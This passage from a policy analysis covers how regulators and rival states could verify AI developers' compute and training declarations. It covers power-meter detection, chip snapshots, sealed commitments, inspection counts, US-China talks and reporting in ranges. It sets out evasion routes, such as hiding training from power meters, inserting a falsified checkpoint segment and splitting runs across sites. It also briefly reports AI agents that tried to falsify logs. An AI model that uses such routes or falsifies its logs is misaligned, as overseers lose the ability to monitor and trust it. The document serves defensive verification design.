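Comparing balances from several quarters would help too. If Acme's unexplained share were 4% for three quarters and then 10%, the regulator could ask what caused the increase. A violator could avoid such a jump by keeping the share at 10% from the start, which would give it about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to use secretly over two quarters.

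A quarterly balance also comes too late to stop most of an undeclared run, but a power meter might reveal the run within a day. In large-scale training, the chips repeat the same steps together, so a data center's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. They simulated a site that had declared only inference, with a meter taking just two readings a second. The method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

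Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways to hide the training. Only one worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale training, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model this way. These results are promising, but they come from simulated power data, and a real site may be noisier. The test also compared training with declared inference, so it may not help much at a site where Acme openly trains one model and secretly trains another.

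### Continuous training, split runs and better methods

This is harder if training has no clear beginning. Suppose Acme stops training new models from scratch and keeps improving one model, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP a week. It would reach 10^25 FLOP after five weeks and 10^26 after 50, without committing resources to a single large run. For such cases, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notice when the developer commits to a training program that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. The length of the period matters, because with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Acme would have to give notice at the outset if the period were a year, but not if it were six months.

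If a model is trained continuously, it is also unclear what an entry in a declaration refers to. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models, but leaves open how this would work. Acme could report, in each update, the total compute used for the whole family and the amount added since the last update. The total would show whether the family had crossed a threshold, and the added amount would show whether training was speeding up.

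**Runs spread across sites or firms** can look small to anyone who sees only part of them. If Acme had 20 sites with 15,000 H100s each, an unexplained 10% of one site's compute would be only 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP over the quarter, less than half the EU's threshold. The balance therefore has to cover the whole company, and it should also cover rented chips. If Acme used 3 × 10^25 FLOP at each of four cloud companies, none of them would see the total of 1.2 × 10^26. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says providers would probably need a shared platform to pool their information. That works only if they can all identify Acme as the same customer, even when it rents through subsidiaries.

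If one firm trains a model and another continues the training, Erben and colleagues would require notice once it is reasonably certain that the combined compute will exceed the threshold. This requires someone to know how much compute each firm uses. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of the EU's law, Biden's order and the UK's voluntary system established an independent technical way to detect runs that developers split across reporting boundaries.

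**Better methods** are the hardest change to see, because Acme's chips, FLOP totals and compute shares could all stay the same while its models improved. *Beyond Training* cites a list of ways to get leading capabilities while staying below a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference. The last would at least show up in Acme's inference volume.

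Outsiders rarely have both the compute figures and the test results needed to recognize an efficiency gain. Only seven of the 62 models in Costa's sample, which isn't a complete list of models, had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the closed models in the sample released in 2026 had a public compute figure. A regulator that received both figures confidentially could make comparisons that the public can't.

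Developers could also disclose more about their methods. Fist and colleagues want companies to return to the openness of a few years ago. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3's design, data and training in detail, and in 2022 Google published measurements of how performance depended on compute, data and model design. Companies now have more to lose by publishing such findings, but they could report some of them privately.

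Lifland warns that improvements may also build up unused while a rule delays training runs. Small experiments could reveal some of these improvements earlier, and Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators should have their own resources to run them. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that some methods help much more at large scale than at small scale, and full-scale experiments are prohibitively expensive. A regulator might first learn of the gains from those methods when a finished model performed far better than expected from its declared compute.

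## How can rival states check declarations without exposing secrets?

China can't threaten Acme with fines as an American regulator can. If a Chinese inspector asked for Acme's job logs, Acme would have to show its most valuable secrets to a rival state, and the inspector couldn't rule out that the American government was helping Acme cheat. A treaty needs checks that still work under those conditions.

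### The four tasks

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four tasks, one for each way of cheating. The table uses Acme to illustrate them.

| What the verifier must confirm | How Acme might cheat |
|---|---|
| Declared uses are accurate | It says it trained a translation model, but it trained a hacking model |
| Declared uses follow the rules | It honestly declares training data that contains prohibited biological sequences, and hopes nobody notices |
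| Declared clusters have no hidden uses | It leaves a month-long training run out of its records |
| No hidden clusters exist | It trains the model at a site it never declared |

The first two tasks put secrets at most risk, because the verifier has to learn something about Acme's models, data and code.

Acme could also spread a violation over several tasks. If a treaty banned runs above 10^25 FLOP, Acme might do 6 × 10^24 in unexplained time on declared chips and another 6 × 10^24 at a hidden site. Neither part alone would exceed the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a buffer, for example by having each check look for violations half as large as the limit.

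### Six layers, and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each a group of similar methods that could, if fully developed, perform all four tasks without the other layers.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the chipmaker | Basic versions are common but probably hackable |
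| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs development and testing |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard chips worked, and trusted computers re-run some of the work | Operators may find ways to fake the evidence | Needs development and testing |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | A small, loyal team may stay silent | Could start soon |
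| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | It's hard to show the evidence to third parties | Already in use |

If three verification layers each had a 70% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, together they would catch it about 97% of the time. But some failures would probably be related. For example, a government that kept a secret project to 50 loyal engineers would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

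The methods that are ready now depend mostly on people, and nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress, but the team found plausible ways to address every practical problem it identified.

### Checking a training run without repeating all of it

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check what a company trained while keeping the model secret. (Chinchilla was a large language model from 2022.) For Acme, it would work roughly like this:

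1. **The chips take snapshots.** At random moments, firmware, which is software built into the chip, briefly pauses a chip and copies the model weights in its memory. Developers split large models across many chips, so each copy holds only part of the model. Acme keeps the copy. The firmware computes a hash of it, a short string that serves as a fingerprint, and stores the hash where Acme can't change it.
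2. **Acme records the run.** This "training transcript" contains the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints of the model saved along the way. Acme gives the verifier hashes of the transcript but not the transcript itself.
3. **Inspectors visit a random sample of chips.** They confirm each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. **Acme accounts for each hash.** It has to identify the training run that produced those weights.
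5. **The verifier re-runs segments.** Starting from one checkpoint, a computer that both sides trust trains the model on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The snapshots must come at random moments because Acme could otherwise load harmless weights just before each one.

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original. It also wouldn't reproduce the weights exactly, because small differences in how chips do arithmetic add up. The verifier therefore has to accept a close match, which gives a developer some room to cheat. Shavit thinks it plausible that a developer would struggle to invent a false training transcript that leads to the same weights, but has not proved it. Baker and colleagues still list detecting such fakes as an open research problem.

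Suppose the transcript of Acme's 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP pre-training run has 1,000 equal segments. Re-running a random 50 would take about 850,000 H100-hours, or five weeks on a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s. If a tenth of the segments were false, the verifier would have a better than 99% chance of picking at least one of them. But Acme might need only one false segment. It could stop at checkpoint 500, secretly use another 10^25 FLOP to teach the model to write malware, and declare the result as checkpoint 501. The verifier would then have only a 5% chance of picking that segment.

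The verifier could improve its chances by first re-running the segments in which the weights changed most. The snapshots help even more, because during the secret training Acme's chips would have stored hashes of weights that appear nowhere in the declared run, and Acme would have to explain them.

### How many chips must inspectors visit?

The chance of finding such a hash depends on how many chips the inspectors visit:

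chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips used × chance that a chip took a snapshot)^chips inspected

Performing 10^25 FLOP in 30 days takes about 3,900 H100s running at full 16-bit speed, or 1.3% of the 300,000 that Acme has if all its chips are H100s. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those used will have taken at least one during the month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 1.2% chance of holding such a snapshot, and inspectors would need to inspect about 190 chips a month for a 90% chance of finding one.

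If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, these odds apply only to runs that reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A snapshot from the first half of such a run doesn't prove a violation, because Acme could have stopped training before it exceeded the limit.

Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Together, those chips would have more computing power than Epoch AI thinks the world has today. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Catching smaller training runs takes proportionally more inspections, so the ban at 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would need roughly 2,300 inspectors.

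The estimate assumes that every chip has the right firmware and that its owner hasn't secretly disabled it. Shavit noted in 2023 that many of the chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. The guarantee also wouldn't cover chips that need exemptions for other work, such as climate modeling.

The chipmaker is a bigger problem between rival states. Nvidia would have to write or approve the firmware for its own chips, so China might suspect that the firmware hides a way to spy on Chinese developers or to switch off the snapshots on American chips. The United States would have similar doubts about Huawei's chips. Physical inspections can reveal that an owner has damaged a chip, but they may miss a flaw that the manufacturer added on purpose.

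### What a sealed commitment proves

When Acme sends the verifier a hash of its training transcript, it makes a sealed commitment. Anyone who later receives the transcript can recompute the hash. If the two hashes match, the transcript existed when Acme made the commitment and has not changed since, because finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. The verifier must receive the commitment before choosing which segments to re-run. Otherwise, Acme could prepare convincing records for only those segments.

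A hash commitment can reveal its contents if they are easy to guess. Suppose Acme commits to its training compute, rounded to two significant figures. There are only 90 possible values from 1.0 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^25, so a rival could hash them all in less than a second and see which one matched Acme's hash. Acme can prevent this by appending a long random number to the figure before hashing it, and keeping that number secret until it opens the commitment.

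A commitment doesn't prove that the record is true. Acme could invent a month of job logs, commit to them and later open them without any mismatch. It could also leave out a data center. The verifier has to find such lies by re-running work, inspecting chips and comparing the record with information from other companies.

Acme might also commit to two versions of its logs and open whichever was more convenient, so the rules should allow only one commitment for each period. Acme could still refuse to open the logs it had hashed, so a treaty would have to treat refusal as a violation. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is a sign of guilt.

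### More transparency can mean less security

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to accept three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Underground tests couldn't always be distinguished from earthquakes with instruments alone, but inspectors could also spy. According to an article in War on the Rocks, each number reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty the government could accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which needed intrusive inspections to verify.

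The article draws on political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument about why arms control is so rare. A state wants enough access to know whether its rival is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. If one side needs at least seven inspections to feel safe and the other can tolerate only three, no number will satisfy both. The conflict is worst when satellites and spies can't establish whether a state is complying and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side, as they can in an AI data center.

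The War on the Rocks article, published in August 2026, warns that better analysis extracts more secrets from the same compliance data, so new technology may not protect secrets even if it lets states learn more with less intrusion. If Acme reported its total chip-hours every day, a rival might learn how long its experiments lasted and when it was preparing a large run. Records of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computing would be in an emergency. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records, even a narrow report might expose military plans.

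The rival can also keep the data and analyze it years later with better AI. A government deciding what to declare has to guess what future systems could infer from the data. This is a good reason to limit how long a verifier may keep records.

It's hard to say how much declarations would add to what rivals already learn. Outsiders can estimate the size of many data centers from satellite images, so declaring capacity may give away little. Daily records of what the chips were doing would probably give away much more.

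### Sharing the answer but not the record

The article recommends designing monitoring systems for "filterability". A system should separate the information needed to check compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. The article admits that it is still conjecture that this can be done reliably against a hostile government.

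The best-developed technical option is Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties combine secret data in a program both have approved. Acme would provide its encrypted model, and the verifier its encrypted tests. The program would run the tests on the model and release only "pass" or "fail". Acme couldn't study the tests to cheat, and the verifier couldn't copy the model's weights from such a short answer.

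The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. However, the partners were cooperating, and Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could hack current versions of the technology. Baker and colleagues also propose small computing clusters that both sides help to guard. These would take in a lot of data but release only short results.

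There is some interest in this approach in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, Dong says cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. That may be true of smaller tasks, but in 2023 Shavit judged the available cryptographic methods too inefficient for checking the largest training runs, and so proposed re-running segments of them.

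Tiered reporting needs less new technology. Acme could give its own government the full FLOP total and job logs, give a joint US-Chinese body its chip inventory and sealed commitments, and let China see only whether the checks had found a problem. But China would have to trust an American regulator for the details, so the joint body would need some right to open sealed records, preferably for weeks it chose itself.

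Less frequent reports also reveal less. A quarterly total gives little information about when Acme runs its experiments, but Acme could finish a forbidden run before the report arrived. Acme could instead commit to its logs every day and open them only if another check, such as a power meter, raised an alarm. The verifier would then know that Acme hadn't rewritten the logs after the alarm, and most of the logs would stay secret.

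### What the main proposals would have states declare

The proposals ask for different information partly because some would limit AI development and others would only give warning of it.

| Proposal | Rule | What the verifier would learn | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10^24 FLOP | Location of all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, new chips, and planned runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | A coalition led by the United States and China, plus each state's own intelligence |
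| War on the Rocks example | Declare and monitor runs above an agreed size | Advance notice of large runs, and tamper-evident records of chip use | A joint technical body |
| Baker and colleagues | Any rule that can be stated in terms of models, data and code | Who owns large clusters and, through confidential technology, how they use them | Left open |

Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, because they doubt that other methods would be reliable enough. The inspectors would first determine whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. The researchers expect better security features in chips to reduce the need for inspections later. They acknowledge that their plan could leak sensitive information, but consider that risk smaller than the danger of superintelligence.

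The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Chip declarations cannot cover this research because someone can work out a new algorithm on a whiteboard, so enforcement would rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

The War on the Rocks example requires less because it doesn't limit development. But a state has little reason to warn its rival if it expects a small lead in AI to become a permanent advantage. According to the article, such a deal is therefore likely to work only if neither side is confident that a small lead would become permanent.

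*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford Martin report, considers many possible agreements and concludes that states could verify many of them without speculative technology. It still estimates, as mentioned earlier, that checking rules about data center computing would take about five years of preparation. The technology may be fairly well understood, but somebody still has to build it, install it and test it against people trying to cheat.

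The checkable claims that Shih and colleagues have in mind would need to be specific. A rival state could probably check the claim "No model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP entered use before passing these tests" if the declaration includes the FLOP total, the tests and the dates, but it couldn't check "We develop AI responsibly." Shih and colleagues' paper discusses oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary approaches to verification. Shavit's scheme needs elements of all three: inspectors, evidence from re-run training segments and special chips.

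Shih and colleagues also recommend research on verification methods that both countries can trust. Such research seems more useful than having one country build a monitoring device and offer it to the other, because the recipient would have to search the device for hidden functions.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but they have not announced an agreement to declare chips, training runs or test results to each other. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, while Washington at first issued no similar statement.

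In September, both governments confirmed the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

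The planned AI incident channel between the US and China could become the first regular AI declaration between the two countries. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He also says how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

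The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes a researcher who says that if American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, it's unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that the attack wasn't deliberate. The agents' logs would be the best evidence, but they might also reveal how an American company trains its models. If the company had made a cryptographic commitment to its logs every hour, it could reveal only the relevant hours and show that nobody had rewritten them since. It would have to make each commitment quickly, because the agents in a similar attack on Hugging Face reportedly tried to falsify logs.

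Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Trump said afterwards that it was good to have safety measures, "at least on a minimal basis". When asked what that meant, he said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

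The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement didn't appear in any written statement. It would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector might be able to confirm which model an army used, but not whether an officer seriously considered the model's advice before approving a strike.

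Relations between the United States and China over chips have meanwhile worsened. The Commerce Department introduced its new limits on remote access to American chips three days before the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A treaty requiring China to declare its chips would be harder to negotiate while the United States is trying to limit how many chips China can use, because China might expect Washington to use the declarations to find smuggled chips.

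The UN Scientific Advisory Board has advised in a brief that self-reporting doesn't replace external verification, but the brief has no legal force. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work together to build the technical capacity for verification. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) favors the more modest "AI safety in parallel". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

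Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Even without a treaty, they could agree on a small trial. Each country would choose one data center that held few secrets, declare it, and let the other test a monitoring device there. Both would learn whether the device worked and how much it revealed.

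## Are categories alone enough for verification?

Almost every rule that a declaration might support sorts training runs or developers into categories, such as runs above or below a limit, or developers that do or don't owe the state a safety framework. The numerical limits in the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also sort activities, for example into those a treaty would ban and those that would need a license. If only the category matters, it seems natural to ask developers to report nothing else.

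### The case for categories

A category is easy to produce, and honest companies that count compute differently would often declare the same one. Depending on what Acme counted, the compute behind one of its models came to 2.4, 3.2, 4.0 or 12 × 10^25 FLOP. Three of those four totals fall in the same category, between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

Categories also reveal very little sensitive information. War on the Rocks warns that a series of aggregate reports may expose the timing of a laboratory's experiments, but a range that changes only every year or two would reveal little about that timing. Rivals that would never exchange daily chip logs might tell each other which range their largest run falls in.

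Categories alone are enough for some regulatory tasks. They can establish that a law applies to a company and help inspectors decide where to go first. If 300 companies declare data centers and 12 of them tick "large operator", a regulator with a small staff can visit those 12 first.

However, a vague declaration may be harder to defend than to sign. The War on the Rocks article points out that domestic opponents can use the uncertainty an agreement leaves to demand even more assurance.

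### Europe's experience with ranges

The EU already requires developers to publish one declaration that relies heavily on categories, a summary of the data used to train each general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), they report the amount of each type of data in one of "three very broad ranges". For text, these are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets and spare developers, especially small ones, unnecessary work.

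A developer that doubled its dataset every year could stay in the middle range for 13 years, and the top range has no upper limit. A July 2026 blog post, *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compares 11 of these filings. Six are in the top range for text, five in the middle and none in the bottom. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5 are in the top range, but so is SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

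The form's yes-or-no questions worked better because they were about kinds of data, and categories lose much less information about kinds than about amounts. Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered that they had used all six kinds of data source on the form, including data from their users, while the Swiss model Apertus-70B used only public datasets.

Simple questions didn't guarantee complete answers, however. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Irish research group AIAL, gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Some summaries covered a whole family of models, even when the developer had trained those models quite differently.

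The Commission designed the summaries mainly for people such as copyright holders, and the AI Office can request more precise figures separately. But a size range with no upper limit, like the one in the summaries, doesn't distinguish figures just above its minimum from much larger ones.

### How long can a range hide growth?

Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. The longest that a developer can grow without leaving a range is:

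years hidden = log(top of range ÷ bottom of range) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

For a range from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and fivefold growth, this gives log 10 ÷ log 5, or about 1.4 years.

| Width of the range | Example | Hidden at fourfold growth | Hidden at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 3.2-fold (half as wide on a logarithmic scale) | 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.8 years | 0.7 years |
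| Twofold | 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 months | 5 months |
| No upper limit | Above 10^26 FLOP | Forever | Forever |

These delays apply to a developer that starts at the bottom of a range. One that starts near the top will soon leave it, but the verifier doesn't know where in the range anyone started. Even when a developer moves up a range, the verifier learns little about how much it has grown. A move from the 10^25 to 10^26 range into the next could mean growth of 1% or almost a hundredfold.

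The open-ended class is the worst of these designs. A developer that reaches 10^26 FLOP and keeps increasing its compute fivefold a year will pass 10^27 after 1.4 years and 10^28 after 2.9, and can truthfully report "above 10^26" the whole time. A regulator could easily improve this by adding a class for each further tenfold increase. It would then notice the growth, though perhaps more than a year late.

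### Two identical declarations

Suppose Acme files the same five categories in January 2027 and January 2028. During that year, its largest training run grows eightfold and the number of AI agents it uses internally grows tenfold.

| Declared in both years | January 2027 | January 2028 | Entry that would reveal the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Large operator" | 200,000 H100-equivalents at 9 sites | 300,000 at 14 sites | Chips at each site, with serial numbers |
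| "Above 10^26 FLOP" | Largest run of 1.1 × 10^26 | Largest run of 8.8 × 10^26 | Total FLOP of each run, with the method |
| "Mainly research" | 52% of compute, or 104,000 H100-equivalents | 64%, or 192,000 | Share for each use, and the total |
| "High cyber capability" | 12 successes in 40 simulated attacks | 36 in 40 | Score on a named test, with the setup and number of attempts |
| "Limited release" | At most 3,000 internal agents at once, without internet access | At most 30,000, with internet access | Peak number of agents, and a list of their tools |

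Every entry is true in both years, so an inspector who checked all five would pass Acme. A worried employee couldn't report a false declaration either, because Acme hasn't made one. If Acme had declared a largest run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in both years, the employee could have told the regulator that the second figure was wrong.

Tenfold ranges would not have revealed Acme's larger run, because both runs fall between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. Ranges half as wide on a log scale would have moved Acme up one class, but a one-class move could mean any growth up to tenfold.

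Satellite images might not have helped much, because Acme already had enough computing power for the second run in January 2027 and only had to give one run a larger share of its chips. At 8-bit speed and 40% utilization, 20,000 H100s could finish the first run in about 80 days, and 150,000 could finish the second in about 86.

Categories can also leave out the number of agents. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 95% of the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident ran OpenAI's internal research model. "Not released" would have accurately described that model whether OpenAI was running one copy or more than 1,100.

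### Categories don't add up

Categories fail most clearly in compute accounting, because adding up wide ranges doesn't give a useful total. Suppose Acme's chips could have performed 9.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter, and Acme declares one run between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP and five between 10^25 and 10^26. The six runs could total anywhere from 1.5 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Acme may have accounted for all of its computing, or it may have as much as 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP left over for undeclared work.

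Ranges can also hide a disagreement between two estimates of the same training run. If Acme's chip records implied 9 × 10^25 FLOP but the size of the model and its training data implied only 1.5 × 10^25, a regulator would want to know why. Both figures fall in the range from 10^25 to 10^26, so a regulator that saw only the range would not notice the sixfold gap.

Reporting only a category also omits the rule used to count compute. A verifier who is told only "below 10^26" can't tell whether that answer depends on leaving out part of the project.

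### Which categories work for which purpose?

The table shows how well a category declaration on each subject serves the three purposes of a declaration, assuming the verifier gets only the category.

| Category | Deciding who must comply | Early warning | Proving that a party keeps to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: "above 10^26 FLOP" | Enough, except close to the threshold | Poor: shows only the first crossing | Not enough: the chips' time has to balance |
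| Sites: "large operator" | Enough | Poor: hides expansion within the class | Not enough: a missing site changes nothing in the declaration |
| Capability: "high cyber capability" | Mostly enough, if everyone uses the same definition | Fair: a new level is informative but may come late | Not enough: someone has to repeat the test |
| Deployment form: "limited release" | Mostly enough, if internal use has its own class | Fair: shows a new form of release but not growth within one | Depends on the limit |

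Whether categories are enough for the last entry depends on the limit, because some deployment rules don't involve quantities. "Acme has not published the model's weights" is a categorical claim that anyone who finds the weights online can disprove, but verifying "Acme runs fewer than 10,000 agents" requires a count.

Categories do so badly in the last column, even though a limit divides training runs into two classes, because Acme can't prove that all of its runs belong in the lower class just by saying so. It has to show what its chips were doing, and that evidence consists of quantities.

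### Precise figures can be false too

A defender of categories could reply that numbers only look more trustworthy, since a dishonest developer can choose false figures that agree with one another. Even honestly reported numbers can mislead. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run is declared at 10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because they repeated some calculations. The European Commission also allows a 30% margin of error, so a declared 2.4 × 10^25 could mean a true total from about 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^25.

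These are good reasons to ask for the method and margin of error along with the number, but weak reasons to accept a range instead, because a regulator can check a number against outside evidence much more strictly. At 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, a run between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP takes between 7 million and 70 million H100-hours, or roughly 5 to 49 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. An electricity meter reading of 20 gigawatt-hours would fit that range, so the regulator would learn almost nothing from it. If Acme had declared 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the regulator would expect about 12 gigawatt-hours and could ask what used the other 8.

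A false number also remains a liability for years, because Acme would have to keep later reports consistent with it and a court could one day compare it with the job logs. A company that declares categories instead of numbers often has no need to lie.

Precision does nothing for completeness, however, because even an exact inventory can leave out a site.

### Designs in between

**Narrower ranges** are the simplest compromise. With twofold ranges, growth could stay hidden for about five months. Going much narrower would make little sense, because a 30% margin of error already spreads the true total over almost a factor of two. But twofold ranges reveal nearly as much as the number itself. They also still leave plenty of room to hide an eleventh run among ten declared ones, because the upper bound for the ten would be twice the lower bound.

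**Publishing categories and reporting quantities to the verifier** would suit a government checking its own companies. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* partly works this way. But the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, so a regulator that wanted to track growth would have to keep making requests.

Dean and Larsen, who propose a similar split for compute shares, also recommend that each report explicitly deny certain evasions, such as having research done on outside computers. Such a denial is also a category, but it is useful because a single counterexample in the records would disprove it.

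Dividing readers this way helps less between rival states, where the verifier may be the reader Acme most wants to keep the number from.

**Sealed figures** could help with that. Acme would declare a range openly and commit to the exact figure in sealed form, which it would open if challenged. A range that never changes gives the verifier no reason to challenge it, so the verifier should probably open some figures at random. If Acme sealed 12 monthly totals and the verifier opened three at random, the verifier would have a 25% chance of opening any particular false one. If four were false, it would have about a 75% chance of opening at least one. The verifier would then need the logs behind the figure to establish that the figure was false. Sealed figures also provide little early warning, since growth within a range stays secret until someone opens the figure.

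In a more ambitious version, machines would add up the quantities. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that sign measurements of their own activity. Under the scheme in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an operator could combine a month of these records into one statement, for instance that a set of chips did no AI work. The verifier would see only a category, and no inspector would have to read the quantities behind it. This would answer most of the objections above if the measurements were reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't yet expect them to be reliable against a determined operator.

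**Categories backed by inspection** already work for some chemicals, whose producers declare ranges and admit inspectors. The nearest equivalent for AI is Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposal to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Holland & Knight describes their access as ongoing and "employee-like". An evaluator with that access could find the FLOP total of a company's largest training run in its records, so the company wouldn't need to declare it. But the evaluator could only look up what the company had recorded, and only for systems the evaluator knew about. A rule that let companies declare categories would therefore still have to require them to measure the exact quantities and keep records of them.
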